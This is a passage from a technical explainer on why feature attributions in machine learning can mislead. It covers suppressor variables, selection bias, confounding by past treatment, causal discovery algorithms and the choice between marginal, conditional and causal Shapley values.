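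A simple check is to compare each feature alone with the outcome. Across all patients, carbohydrate shows no association with diabetes and body mass index shows a positive one, so the attributions of both are suspect. But a real cause can also fail this check. If an outcome occurs exactly when two coin tosses differ, the tosses determine it, yet neither toss alone is associated with it.

### Which methods credit suppressors

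Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a case simple enough for exact formulas. In its simplest form, the first feature is the outcome plus some noise, x₁ = y + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. Neither a glance at x₂ nor any model built on it could predict y, but x₁ − x₂ recovers y perfectly. The best model thus gives the suppressor a weight of −1. In the general version the noise in the two features is only correlated, and the results are:

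| Method | What it does | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Averages a feature's added contribution over all orders | Yes |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles the feature and measures the loss of accuracy | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Sets the feature to each value in every case and averages the predictions | Yes |
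| Counterfactual explanation | Finds the nearest inputs that change the decision | Yes |
| M-plot | Averages the predictions of cases that actually have each value | No |
| FIRM | Measures how much the averages in an M-plot vary | No |
| Pattern | Computes the covariance of the feature with the prediction | No |

The last three methods compare one feature with the predictions across real cases and hold nothing else fixed. High values of x₂ come with high noise in x₁, and the two cancel in the prediction, so no relationship remains between x₂ and the prediction. Most of the other methods depend on how the prediction responds when x₂ changes and x₁ does not, and in that case the suppressor matters.

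In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on simulated data, so they knew which features were related to the outcome. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 64 features. The features were pixels of a small picture, but the models were linear and treated them like columns of a table. Each method's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen related feature above a randomly chosen unrelated one, so guessing would score 0.5. Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at about 0.6, even when the model's predictions were almost perfect. SHAP, averaged over cases, did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1.

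Haufe and colleagues require that an explanation method give significant importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the *statistical association property*. SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all lack it. A method that meets this modest requirement could still give importance to features that are confounded with the outcome or caused by it.

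An explanation that credits a suppressor can describe the model correctly. The best model for diabetes does use the carbohydrate figure, and without it a doctor would put the light-breakfast patient's chance of diabetes at 7% instead of 96%. The benchmark paper accepts that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to delete unused columns. But both object that most people want explanations for other purposes. Suppose the normal level of a blood marker differs between the sexes, but the disease it indicates is equally common in both. A good model corrects the marker for sex. A clinician who sees "sex" in the explanation may conclude that sex affects the disease, and one who knows that it doesn't may reject a sound model.

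The reply is right about the model, but a reader can still mistake the breakfast's 44 points for an effect on the disease, as with Tom's office plant. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Stefan Haufe is an author of all four works on suppressors, and the benchmark was designed to contain strong suppressors. Wilming and colleagues say that the influence of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

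### Selection of rows and values

Collider bias can also enter the data before anyone fits a model. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, of whom 600 renew and 300 have called support. Calling is unrelated to renewing, so 180 of the callers renew, as do 420 of the other 700. To save space, the company deletes the records of customers who neither renewed nor called. In the remaining 720 records, 60% of callers renewed, compared with 100% of the rest. A model fitted to these records will give a support call a large negative attribution. Testing the model on held-back records will seem to confirm the result, because they went through the same deletion.

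Nothing in the explanation looks wrong, so the analyst has to start outside the table by finding out how cases got into it and whether the outcome, or something related to it, affected which ones did. Comparing the number of rows with the number of customers the company ever had would reveal this deletion.

People also select which values to record. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted death from pneumonia for 14,199 patients. Their model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Most patients had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test used partly to check for kidney problems. The zero meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. Heart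 rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

When a dataset records an unmeasured blood urea nitrogen as 0, an attribution to that value partly reflects a doctor's impression of the patient. A histogram of the raw values will usually reveal such codes, and the analyst can then put "not measured" in a separate column. Lasko and colleagues warn that decisions about what to measure differ between hospitals, and even between specialists looking at the same patient, so a model that relies on these decisions may fail elsewhere.

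### Past treatment decisions

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of their programs learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

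The researchers' neural networks were the most accurate models, but they had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could see what else they had learned. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights people could inspect and correct. Two decades later, a model built by Caruana and colleagues learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

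Later writers disagree about what went wrong. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) calls the treatment policy a confounding factor. In the graph asthma → intensive care → survival, however, treatment is a mediator. Asthma did improve a patient's chances of survival in these hospitals, because doctors responded to it with intensive care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) places the error in the outcome, because the data recorded deaths under the care each patient received, while the researchers wanted the risk if all patients received the same care. Lasko and colleagues argue similarly that the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent the patient home.

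Lasko and colleagues' account fits the graph best, and it affects how the model can be repaired. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would give asthmatic patients the same prediction as similar patients without asthma, which is probably still too low for somebody who goes home. Redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma raises the risk for patients sent home, which can't be learned from these records because they describe patients who received hospital care. None of the 46 features records what treatment a patient went on to get, so the analyst cannot adjust for treatment.

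When past treatment affects an explanation, a known danger typically appears protective. In milder cases, the danger may only look smaller than it is, which is harder to notice. It helps to ask, for each feature, whether anybody saw its value and acted on it before the outcome occurred. The same question applies outside medicine, for example when a bank watches risky borrowers more closely or a school gives struggling pupils extra lessons.

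### Chance

With enough features, some will correlate with the outcome by chance. If a table has 200 features unrelated to the outcome, a test at the usual 5% level will flag about ten of them. Bell and Wang illustrate this with a correlation between the phase of the moon and air quality that disappears in a new sample.

Models that combine many features can fit chance patterns in their training data even when no single feature stands out. In one condition of the suppressor benchmark, none of the 64 features was related to the outcome. Models fitted to 800 cases still classified about 60% of those cases correctly, but only half of new cases, no better than guessing. An analyst who computed Shapley values for such a model would still get a value for every feature.

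Testing on held-back cases reliably reveals only one source in this list, chance, provided that nobody used those cases to choose the features or the model. The analyst can compute permutation importance on them, or shuffle the outcome column and refit the model several times to see how large the importances get when no feature has a real relationship to the outcome. Discounts would pass both tests, because the same sales staff gave the held-back customers their discounts.

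## Sorting features into causes, effects and correlates

After ruling out chance, an analyst who has to give advice must still find out whether a feature affects the outcome directly or indirectly, results from it, or does none of these. A high importance ranking does not establish that a feature is a cause.

### Why a ranking can't do it

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, constructed an example in which the only feature that is not a cause comes first. Three unrelated features, A, B and C, affect the outcome T. They also affect a fourth feature, here called Z:

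T = A + B + C + noise,  Z = A + B + C + separate noise.

All the terms on the right have the same variance. Z neither affects T nor results from it. Ma and Tourani let v(S) be the share of the variance in T that a linear regression on the features in S explains. How much Z adds to that share depends on how many of the causes the regression already has:

| Causes already included | Added by Z |
|---|---|
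| None | 0.563 |
| One | 0.333 |
| Two | 0.125 |
| All three | 0 |

The Shapley value of Z is the average of these four numbers, 0.255, while each of the real causes has a value of only 0.165. Z's value is higher because it combines information about all three causes in a single column.

The zero in the last row is more useful than the average, which hides it. Ma and Tourani prove that a feature with an arrow to or from the outcome always adds something, whatever other features the model has, so a single zero rules out a direct link between Z and T. The proof assumes an ideally accurate model and a condition called faithfulness, explained below.

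An indirect cause can also outrank the direct ones. In another of Ma and Tourani's examples, C affects A and B, and T usually occurs when A and B are equal. Knowing A alone raises prediction accuracy from 50% to only 52.5%, but knowing C alone raises it to 82% because C gives a lot of information about both A and B. C gets a Shapley value of 0.219, more than A and B together (0.181). Both examples are artificial, and Ma and Tourani don't establish how often this happens in real data.

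In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated eight features that all correlate strongly with an outcome Y. One of them, X, has a correlation of 0.92 with Y and affects it through a mediator D, so that raising X by one unit raises Y by two. Another feature, H, is an effect of Y and almost a copy of it. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, both the built-in importance measure and SHAP gave nearly all the importance to H, so X looked irrelevant.

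When Vowels removed H, the forest relied mainly on D and on C, a distant cause, and made little use of K, which affects Y directly. Vowels calls this unpredictable, but the equations suggest that the forest didn't need K because C and D together almost determine it.

Different importance measures can pick out different features in the same model. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated data from a known causal graph and set up a linear model that used only two features, X₂ and X₃. Permutation importance picked out both. Conditional feature importance, which shuffles a feature while accounting for the values of the others, picked out only X₃, because X₂ added no information beyond the other features. A conditional version of SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide up a model's accuracy, gave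 importance to every feature, including those the model did not use. All three results are correct, but none shows the direction of causation. They describe, respectively, the model's use of a feature, the feature's unique information and its total information.

### The Markov blanket

A linear regression on Vowels's eight features gave substantial weight only to K, D and H. K and D are the direct causes of Y, and H is its effect. Together they form the *Markov blanket* of Y, a set of features that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting Y. Ma and Tourani call the smallest such set the *Markov boundary*. In a faithful graph, that set contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

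The diabetes example shows why the best predictors include more than causes. Risk factors make the disease more or less likely, but the glucose reading is evidence of whether this patient has it. Carbohydrate intake belongs in the Markov blanket because it helps the model interpret that reading. The blanket excludes indirect causes because the direct causes make them redundant. An analyst who selects features only for accuracy may therefore keep carbohydrate intake and drop an indirect cause that would have been easy to change.

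Whether a feature belongs to the Markov blanket also depends on which other columns the table has. When predicting storms, a barometer reading belongs to the blanket if the table doesn't record atmospheric pressure, but if it does, the reading adds nothing to the prediction.

### Time order and domain knowledge

The easiest way to sort features is to check when each one took its value, which requires no algorithm. If a feature took its value before the outcome began, any causation between them must run from the feature to the outcome, but a confounder could still explain their correlation.

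Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the features of 16 prediction tasks by hand. The tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and used these labels:

| Label | Requirement | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
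| Causal | The feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | The feature is causal, or affects the outcome but may also result from it, or plausibly affects it | Obesity, exercise, alcohol |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, health insurance |

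Nastl and Hardt classify 4 of the 25 features for diabetes as causal, 17 as arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 as anti-causal. Obesity is hard to classify because it raises the risk of diabetes, but treating diabetes with insulin can also make patients gain weight. Labeling it only a cause or only an effect would leave out one of these relationships. Nastl and Hardt add that even the features they label causal may be confounded with the outcome.

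### The PC algorithm

When domain knowledge is not enough, an analyst can try to infer a causal graph from data, which is called *causal discovery*. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest methods. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever the two variables are independent, either across all cases or among cases that agree on some of the other variables. Then it works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can.

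Take the thousand days of barometer readings. Reading and storm are associated across all days, so PC at first keeps the line between them. Among days with the same pressure they are independent, so PC then deletes it, leaving

reading — pressure — storm.

It can't go any further, even with more days of data, because the true graph is Markov equivalent to both the chain from reading to storm and the chain from storm to reading.

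PC can infer the direction of more arrows when the graph contains a collider. Suppose a clinic records carbohydrate intake, diabetes and the glucose reading, and sends a letter to patients whose reading is high.

1. PC draws all six possible lines.
2. Carbohydrate and diabetes are unrelated across all patients, so PC deletes the line between them.
3. Among patients with the same reading, neither carbohydrate nor diabetes says anything more about who gets a letter. PC deletes those two lines as well, and the remaining three all meet at the glucose reading.
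4. If the reading affected carbohydrate or diabetes, those two would be associated across all patients. They aren't, so both arrows must point to the reading.
5. If the letter affected the reading, carbohydrate and the letter would be unrelated across all patients. They are related, so the last arrow runs from the reading to the letter.

PC has now recovered the whole graph without using any dates. If the table also recorded appetite, which affects carbohydrate intake, PC would leave the line between them undirected, since either direction would fit the data.

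These deductions depend on *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. If intensive care had exactly offset the extra danger that asthma poses to pneumonia patients, asthma and survival would look unrelated, and PC would delete a real arrow. PC also assumes that no hidden confounder affects two of the columns, which is false for the renewal table.

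### Hidden confounders, noise and environments

Fast causal inference (FCI) extends PC to tables with hidden confounders. Its graphs have extra marks to show what remains uncertain. In the clinic example, FCI would still rule out an effect of the glucose reading on carbohydrate intake, but it would leave open whether carbohydrate affects the reading or a hidden variable affects both. It could still establish that the reading affects the letter. If the reading and the letter were associated only because of a hidden confounder, the reading would be a collider between carbohydrate and that confounder, and carbohydrate would help to predict the letter among patients with the same reading. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani et al., 2025) uses graphs learned with allowance for hidden confounders to separate features that affect a model's *prediction*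 from those merely associated with it.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) uses the shape of the noise to find causal directions that PC cannot. Suppose you roll two dice, where X is the first die and Y is the total, so X affects Y. Subtracting X from Y leaves the second die, which ranges from 1 to 6 whatever X is. In the wrong direction, the best straight-line guess of X from Y is half of Y. This guess is exactly right when Y is 2, but it can be off by as much as 2.5 when Y is 7. The size of the error depends on Y, which shows that Y is not the cause. If the variables were bell-shaped (Gaussian), the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions and the method would fail. LiNGAM also doesn't suit a yes-or-no outcome such as renewal, because that isn't a straight-line function of its causes plus independent noise.

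Invariant causal prediction (ICP) needs data from several environments, such as hospitals or regions. As Nastl and Hardt explain, it relies on the idea that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, even if other variables change. Imagine a second weather station where pressure is low on 40% of days instead of 20%, and the barometer is right only 70% of the time. The chance of a storm is then:

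| Given | First station | Second station |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 31% |
| Low reading | 59% | 45% |
| Low pressure | 70% | 70% |
| Low reading and low pressure | 70% | 70% |

ICP tests every set of features and keeps the sets that predict the outcome in the same way in every environment. Here it keeps pressure alone and pressure together with the reading. It then returns the features that all the kept sets share, which is only pressure. But if pressure had been low equally often at both stations, the overall storm rate would also have been the same at both, so the empty set would have passed and ICP would have returned no features.

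| Method | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness, no hidden confounders, no cycles | A graph with some lines undirected |
| FCI | Faithfulness, no cycles | A graph that marks where hidden confounders are possible |
| LiNGAM | Straight-line effects, non-Gaussian noise, no hidden confounders, no cycles | A fully directed graph |
| ICP | Environments that do not act directly on the outcome, no hidden confounders of the outcome | Some of the direct causes, or none |

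### Shapley values inside causal discovery

*ReX* (Renero, Maestre and Ochoa, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that uses Shapley values to search for a causal graph. The method fits a model to predict each column from the others, and treats columns with large Shapley values as candidate direct causes. Later steps use the noise to choose the directions of the edges, and also remove cycles. Renero and colleagues warn that the attributions are not themselves causal explanations.

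The justification starts from Ma and Tourani's result that a feature adds nothing when it is independent of the target given the features already known. However, ReX uses a feature's average contribution, and the derivation assumes that a feature adds roughly the same amount whenever it adds anything. That assumption is false for Z, whose non-zero contributions range from 0.125 to 0.563, so Z could easily become a candidate cause of T.

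ReX did better than established methods on simulated tables. On a well-known set of protein measurements, Renero and colleagues report a precision of 0.952 and "no incorrect edges". A precision of 0.952 means about one proposed edge in twenty is wrong, so they must have counted edges differently for the two claims.

### How reliable the graphs are

A method's success on simulated tables is a poor guide to its success on real ones. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 discovery methods, including PC, LiNGAM and several neural networks pretrained on large numbers of simulated graphs. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and is 1 for a perfect graph. FoundCause, a pretrained method, led on the main simulated tables with 0.62 but scored 0.21 on 13 real ones. The best score on the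 real tables without experimental data was 0.39.

*TabCausal* (2026), which introduces another pretrained method, reports that the older methods did worse on the same collection of real tables. PC scored 0.18 and LiNGAM 0.13, while a control that puts the variables in random order and then runs regressions scored 0.24. But the control made about twice as many errors, counted as arrows to add, delete or reverse. It presumably drew many arrows and got some right by luck.

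These scores have weaknesses. Li and colleagues note that the "true" graphs for the real tables come from experts or experiments and that nobody has independently verified them. A score for directed arrows may also underrate PC, which deliberately leaves some lines undirected. Still, more rows probably wouldn't improve the methods' scores much. On simulated tables with 30 variables, Li and colleagues found that most of the improvement came by 1,000 rows and that scores levelled off after 2,000.

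Nastl and Hardt got similar results on their prediction tasks. PC found at least one direct cause of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14 and ICP in 1 of 6. For unemployment, PC listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, but Nastl and Hardt regard it as a result of being unemployed.

Language models can also supply graphs, since they are trained on much of what experts have written. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published graphs. The models wrongly answered yes for 40.0% of indirect causes and 36.0% of reversed arrows, compared with 28.2% of other pairs without a direct arrow. More than four fifths of the mistakes about indirect causes and reversed arrows came with a stated confidence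 of at least 80%. The models evidently detected that variables were related but often misidentified how.

The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026, so better models may make fewer mistakes. Larger models did better on five of the six graphs but not on the biggest, which has 186 variables with cryptic names. Some of the successes may also come from models having memorised the graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a small OpenAI model reproduced a famous medical graph called Asia almost perfectly, but showed little or no memory of four others. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's reading of variable descriptions with statistics, found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results.

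Kumar and colleagues recommend treating such answers as soft prior information that needs outside checking. A language model can help someone explaining a prediction by listing possible causes and confounders for a domain expert to consider. A mistake about whether a cause is direct may do little harm, but mistaking an effect for a cause could lead to advice to treat a symptom.

### Training on causes alone

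If sorting succeeds, the model could be retrained on the causes alone, so that the explanation lists only causes. The model might also stay accurate for longer, because a causal relationship should survive changes that break other associations. Nastl and Hardt tested this second possibility. For each of their 16 tasks, they trained separate models on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features, then tested them on data from the original setting and from a new one. In the diabetes task, for example, the new data came from people of other races.

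In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the original and new settings, within statistical error. In 7 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting. Models trained with methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

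The causal sets were sometimes tiny. Nastl and Hardt kept 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital, so a loss of accuracy is hardly surprising. But the arguably causal sets were much larger and still did not predict better than the full tables. The result also did not depend on a few doubtful labels, since adding or removing single features made little difference. The one exception was in predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tested, which is plainly a cause, improved accuracy in the new setting.

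This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a model using all the direct causes has the smallest *worst-case* error when other variables may change without limit. Ordinary changes between regions or groups are milder, and a symptom that is slightly less reliable in a new region is still informative. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal models may have an advantage when changes are more drastic, for example when a model trained on pneumonia patients in hospital must predict deaths among those treated elsewhere.

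Deleting the other features wouldn't make the explanation safe either. The discount is a direct cause of renewal, so it would stay in the model and still look harmful. It is usually better to predict with every feature that will be available and to answer causal questions with a separate analysis.

### Is explanation causal discovery in disguise?

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that researchers disagree about explanation methods because they neglect the standard for judging them, the true causal model. This model consists of the causal graph and the equations and noise that generate every variable. Karimi sorts the questions people ask into six types, which concern the distribution of the data, the factors behind it, how the model turns inputs into outputs, its internal mechanisms, why it made a decision, and what would have changed the decision.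 One theorem states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, and another states that any different causal model gets at least one wrong.

The second theorem is weaker than it sounds because Karimi assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows immediately that a wrong model gives a wrong answer to at least one of them. Karimi replies that the theorems define an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate but never reach. That is a reasonable use of an ideal, but it doesn't show that a particular user needs the whole causal model, since a manager asking about discounts, for example, can do without the causes of the regional economy.

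The argument also combines two causal systems. Karimi acknowledges that questions about the model's weights concern the model's own causal structure, while questions about bias in the data concern the world's. The model's structure is in the code, and an analyst can test it by changing inputs. Only questions about the outcome require the harder task of causal discovery, and the algorithms for it are still unreliable in the tests on real tables. Karimi accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

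Other researchers propose different standards. *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* treats explanations as summary statistics of complicated functions and argues that users need to know what each statistic means. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* asks anyone who proposes an explanation method to name a task that it helps people do better. On that view, people need a causal model for tasks such as deciding what to change, but not for checking whether a column is leaked.

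### What a partial ordering is enough for

An analyst who cannot draw the whole graph can often put the features into a rough causal order. In the renewal example, the state of the economy, the last upgrade and the sales calls might come first. Usage, interactions and the discount would come next, then ad spend and reported bugs, and finally renewal. The analyst doesn't have to decide how usage and interactions affect each other.

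Such an order prevents some bad advice. If diabetes comes before the glucose reading, nobody will recommend lowering the reading to cure the disease. The order also helps an analyst choose what to hold fixed when estimating an effect. To estimate the effect of ad spend, the analyst should hold usage and the last upgrade fixed, because both come earlier and affect spending. To estimate the effect of sales calls, the analyst should let interactions vary, because they come later. Some attribution methods also accept a partial order as input.

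Time order shows only which effects are possible. Ad spend and the discount both come before renewal, but the discount has a small effect on it and ad spend has none.

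## Crediting features for the model's output with Shapley values

A rough causal order also helps in computing Shapley values, because it can affect how the software fills in missing features. To calculate v(S), the software fills in every feature outside S many times and averages the predictions. Sarpong and Commey point out that the rule for filling them in is a choice users rarely see.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

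Let f be the model, $x_S$ the known values of the case, and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing features, which vary from case to case. The three main rules are:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The marginal rule copies values for the missing features from randomly chosen rows of the table. The conditional rule uses only rows that match the known features. The causal rule uses the values that the missing features would take if someone intervened to set the known ones.

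In the renewal simulation, the company spends more on advertising to heavy users, so an arrow runs from monthly usage to ad spend. Suppose the software has revealed that a customer is a heavy user but not the ad spend for that customer. The marginal rule draws ad spend from all customers, including light users, while the conditional rule draws it only from other heavy users. The causal rule gives the same result as the conditional one here, because raising usage would also raise ad spend.

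If the software reveals a high ad spend first, the conditional rule fills in the usage of customers with a similar ad spend, who are mostly heavy users. The causal rule fills in the usage of all customers, because extra advertising does not change how much anyone uses the product.

Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that almost all packages compute only marginal values. They add that an older option in TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for models such as XGBoost, is meant to estimate conditional values but is often severely biased. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent TreeSHAP releases use the marginal rule by default, under the name "interventional". That name refers to interventions on the model's inputs and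 does not mean that the values show effects in the world.

### The case for marginal values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v(S) by the conditional rule and approximated it with the marginal rule, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is the right definition.

Since the inputs cause the output, they reason, we should imagine setting an input by hand to find out how much it matters. Typing a new income into a loan form does not change the age on the form, even if income and age are related among real applicants. The other inputs keep their usual distribution, so

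$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal rule.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that uses only the first of two features, f = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X₂ always equals X₁. For a case where both are 1, the rules give:

| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
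| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, X₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4, the same as X₁'s, even though the model never uses X₂. Under the marginal rule, X₂ adds nothing in either order and X₁ gets the whole 1/2. An auditor checking whether a model uses applicants' ethnicity could therefore get a false alarm from conditional values if ethnicity correlates with a feature the model does use.

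Janzing and colleagues also tested both rules on linear models, with simulated features and with smartphone sensor data, and the marginal rule gave smaller errors. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. For a linear model, this is the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional rule could hardly have done better, and their argument about inputs is stronger evidence than the test.

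### Combinations that never occur

The marginal rule can create impossible cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from US census data, where filling in a missing feature at random can produce someone who has never married but whose relationship is "husband". Jullum and colleagues object that a model's output for implausible combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance.

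The two-feature example shows how much this can matter. Compare f = x₁ with two other models, one that uses only x₂ and one that computes x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). Since the features are always equal, all three models make the same prediction for every case that can occur. When both features are 1, the Shapley values are:

| Model | Marginal values (X₁, X₂) | Conditional values (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
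| x₂ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The large marginal values for the last model come entirely from what it would output if the features differed. A developer may want to know this, because the link between the features could break when a supplier changes how it records one of them. The numbers 5.5 and −5 are misleading for someone who only wants to know what each feature reveals about the predictions for real cases.

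Conditional values are also harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so analysts must approximate it for different sets of known features. There are 256 such sets with eight features and more than a million with twenty. Jullum and colleagues' software can either draw the missing values from an estimated distribution or fit regressions that predict the model's output from the known features. With either method, estimation errors can change the attributions even though the model stays the same.

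### Causes that act through other features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues raise a different objection to marginal values in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). A genetic marker may affect a prediction only by changing other features in the table. The model does not use the marker's own column, so the marker's marginal value is zero, even though the marker may be the root cause of every feature the model does use. Heskes and colleagues therefore treat a feature and the corresponding model input as the same thing, and let a change in one feature affect the others as it would in the world.

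Suppose the model f = 2x₂ has two features, X₁ and X₂, that both average zero. When X₁ = x₁, X₂ averages half that value, so E[X₂ | x₁] = 0.5x₁. In a model that predicts bike rentals, X₁ might describe the season and X₂ the temperature. For a case with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0.

Under the marginal rule, revealing X₁ does not change the expected prediction, and the credits for (X₁, X₂) are (0, 6). Under the conditional rule, revealing X₁ first raises the expected value of X₂ to 2 and the expected prediction to 4. Revealing X₂ then adds the remaining 2. In the other order, revealing X₂ first adds 6, and revealing X₁ then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives credits of (2, 4). If X₁ causes X₂ and nothing else links them, the causal rule also gives (2, 4), because setting X₁ to 4 would raise X₂ to 2 on average.

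Causal values have the advantage that an analyst can split them into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose feature i joins the known features S, and R stands for the features still missing. Its total contribution is

$$E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - E[f(x_S, X_{R \cup i}) \mid do(x_S)].$$

Heskes and colleagues add and subtract a middle term, $E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$. In this term the model receives the new value of feature i, but the missing features do not yet respond to it. The contribution then splits into

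$$\text{direct} = E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(x_S, X_{R \cup i}) \mid do(x_S)],$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)].$$

The direct part is the change in the model's output from putting in the new value. The indirect part is the further change in output when the missing features change in response to it. Averaging each part over all feature orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

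For f = 2x₂, the direct part of X₁ is zero in both orders. Its indirect part is 4 if X₁ comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 2. If the model were x₁ + 2x₂, X₁ would get a direct part of 4 and an indirect part of 2, and X₂ would get 4. These add up to the new prediction of 10. The marginal values would be (4, 6), because they include only direct parts. "Direct" here means that the model uses the feature's own column, not that the feature directly causes the outcome.

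Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. An XGBoost model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, both days with a temperature of about 13°C. The marginal values were nearly the same for both predictions and gave most of the credit to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, and differed between the days. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain events, since people compare what happened with what would be normal, but they did not test this on users.

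### Revealing causes before effects

Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional rule but change which orders count. An ordinary Shapley value averages over all orders, while an *asymmetric Shapley value* uses weights:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

Here π is an order of the features, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. To favour root causes, Frye and colleagues give equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and zero to the rest. If X₁ causes X₂ in the example, the only permitted order is X₁, then X₂. X₁ gets 4 and X₂ gets the 2 it adds afterwards, so the credits change from (2, 4) to (4, 2).

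The analyst needs to specify only a partial order of the features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Only one in 495 possible orders meets this requirement. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps to predict later features such as occupation and working hours. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) describes a way to speed up such calculations by grouping equivalent orders instead of listing them all.

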